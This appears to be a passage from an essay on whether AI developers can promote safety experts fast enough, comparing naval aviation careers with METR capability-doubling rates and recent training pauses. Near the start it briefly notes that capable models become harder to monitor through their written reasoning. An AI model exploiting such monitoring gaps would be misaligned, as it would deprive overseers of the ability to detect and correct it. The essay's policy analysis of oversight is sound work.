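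A successful promotion pathway can also advance people who are wrong, as it did in the Army Air Corps. Many safety researchers now depend on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If a developer fills its senior posts with experts in one method, those experts may defend it after it stops working. Promoting people who have found faults in their own methods would reduce this danger somewhat.

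### Promotion time and AI progress

A pathway may be too slow even if it works. U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's New Ways of War* (2014) describes institutions in his account as changing at a "generational pace," however fast technology advances. AI is an extreme case of fast-moving technology. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR's doubling time for the years since 2019 was closer to seven months, while the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found about four months, using a stricter success rate.

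The table compares these rates with the careers of two naval aviators, using the slower and faster figures of seven and four months.

| Career step | Years | Doublings at seven months each | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest King, from learning to fly to commanding a carrier (1927–30) | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| King, from learning to fly to heading the Bureau of Aeronautics (1927–33) | 6 | 10 | 18 |
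| John Towers, from learning to fly to heading the bureau (1911–39) | 28 | 48 | 84 |

King's route was quick because he was already a senior captain when he learned to fly. Even over a period as short as his first three years, nine doublings would multiply the length of the tasks by 512, turning a one-hour task into about three months of full-time work. Eighteen doublings would turn it into roughly 130 years of work. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. They show only that people who start to specialise in AI safety today may be dealing with very different systems by the time they reach the top, unless progress slows a great deal.

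The measure has serious limits. METR's tasks are mostly in software and similar fields, and a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many jobs. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. The comparison also assumes that every doubling makes a safety specialist's experience equally out of date, but some of that experience, such as knowing how to design an honest test, may stay useful for decades.

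Young AI companies can make a strong case that they don't need a generation to change, because they promote people much faster than navies do. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so hardly anyone at either has a long career there to protect. A chief executive can appoint a 30-year-old to a senior post without waiting for a selection board, or hire someone who is already respected elsewhere. Amodei went from co-writing a safety paper to heading a developer in about five years, and Wang went from intern to helping lead the safety-case programme in about six.

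But five years is about fifteen doublings at the faster rate. Even someone a company promotes in a day can't have years of experience with a kind of model that did not exist last year. Being able to appoint people quickly also makes a pathway less secure, since the company can remove a head of safety just as quickly. Young researchers deciding whether to specialise will have noticed that the team Sutskever and Leike led lasted less than a year.

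Leaders' attachment to their old specialities may not be the main obstacle. Rosen's reformers had to overcome battleship officers who had spent their careers learning a different way to fight. At OpenAI, if Frenkel and colleagues are right, the employees' warning failed because of a release date. Executives with no old speciality to protect can still put the schedule first because of pressure from competitors and investors. Promoting people who understand safety would help only if they were able to delay a release, and that may require the kind of outside pressure Posen described.

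### What slower progress would buy

If Rosen is right, extra time is valuable even before politicians become worried, because senior people can use quiet years to train their successors. On Posen's account, much of that time would be wasted. Even on Rosen's account, the time would have to go to the right work, since a developer that spent an extra year training the same kinds of specialists would end up with much the same leadership.

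Short pauses mainly help with daily work. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and said it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incidents. At four months per doubling, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Anthropic's month-long freeze in April shows that engineers can find and fix many faults in that time, but six weeks is too short to build a career.

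A long slowdown would help much more with careers. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, someone who needed six years to reach a position of authority would see nine doublings in that time instead of eighteen. More of what she had learned at the start would still apply by the time she could make decisions. She would also have time to discover that she had been wrong about a few models, which is hard when each one is obsolete before anyone has finished studying it. A government institute would benefit similarly, because its testers could follow a model from its first evaluation through a year or two of use and learn which of their warnings had been justified.

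In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Eric Drexler argues that institutions should prepare detailed plans now for a late change of strategy, so that leaders have something ready when events force them to reconsider. Such plans take few resources to prepare and do not require anyone to agree to a slowdown yet. But the US Navy could not carry out its early carrier proposals until it had trained crews and officers who believed in them. Institutions preparing for AI risks could likewise use extra time to have people practise the plans, and then put some of those people in charge.
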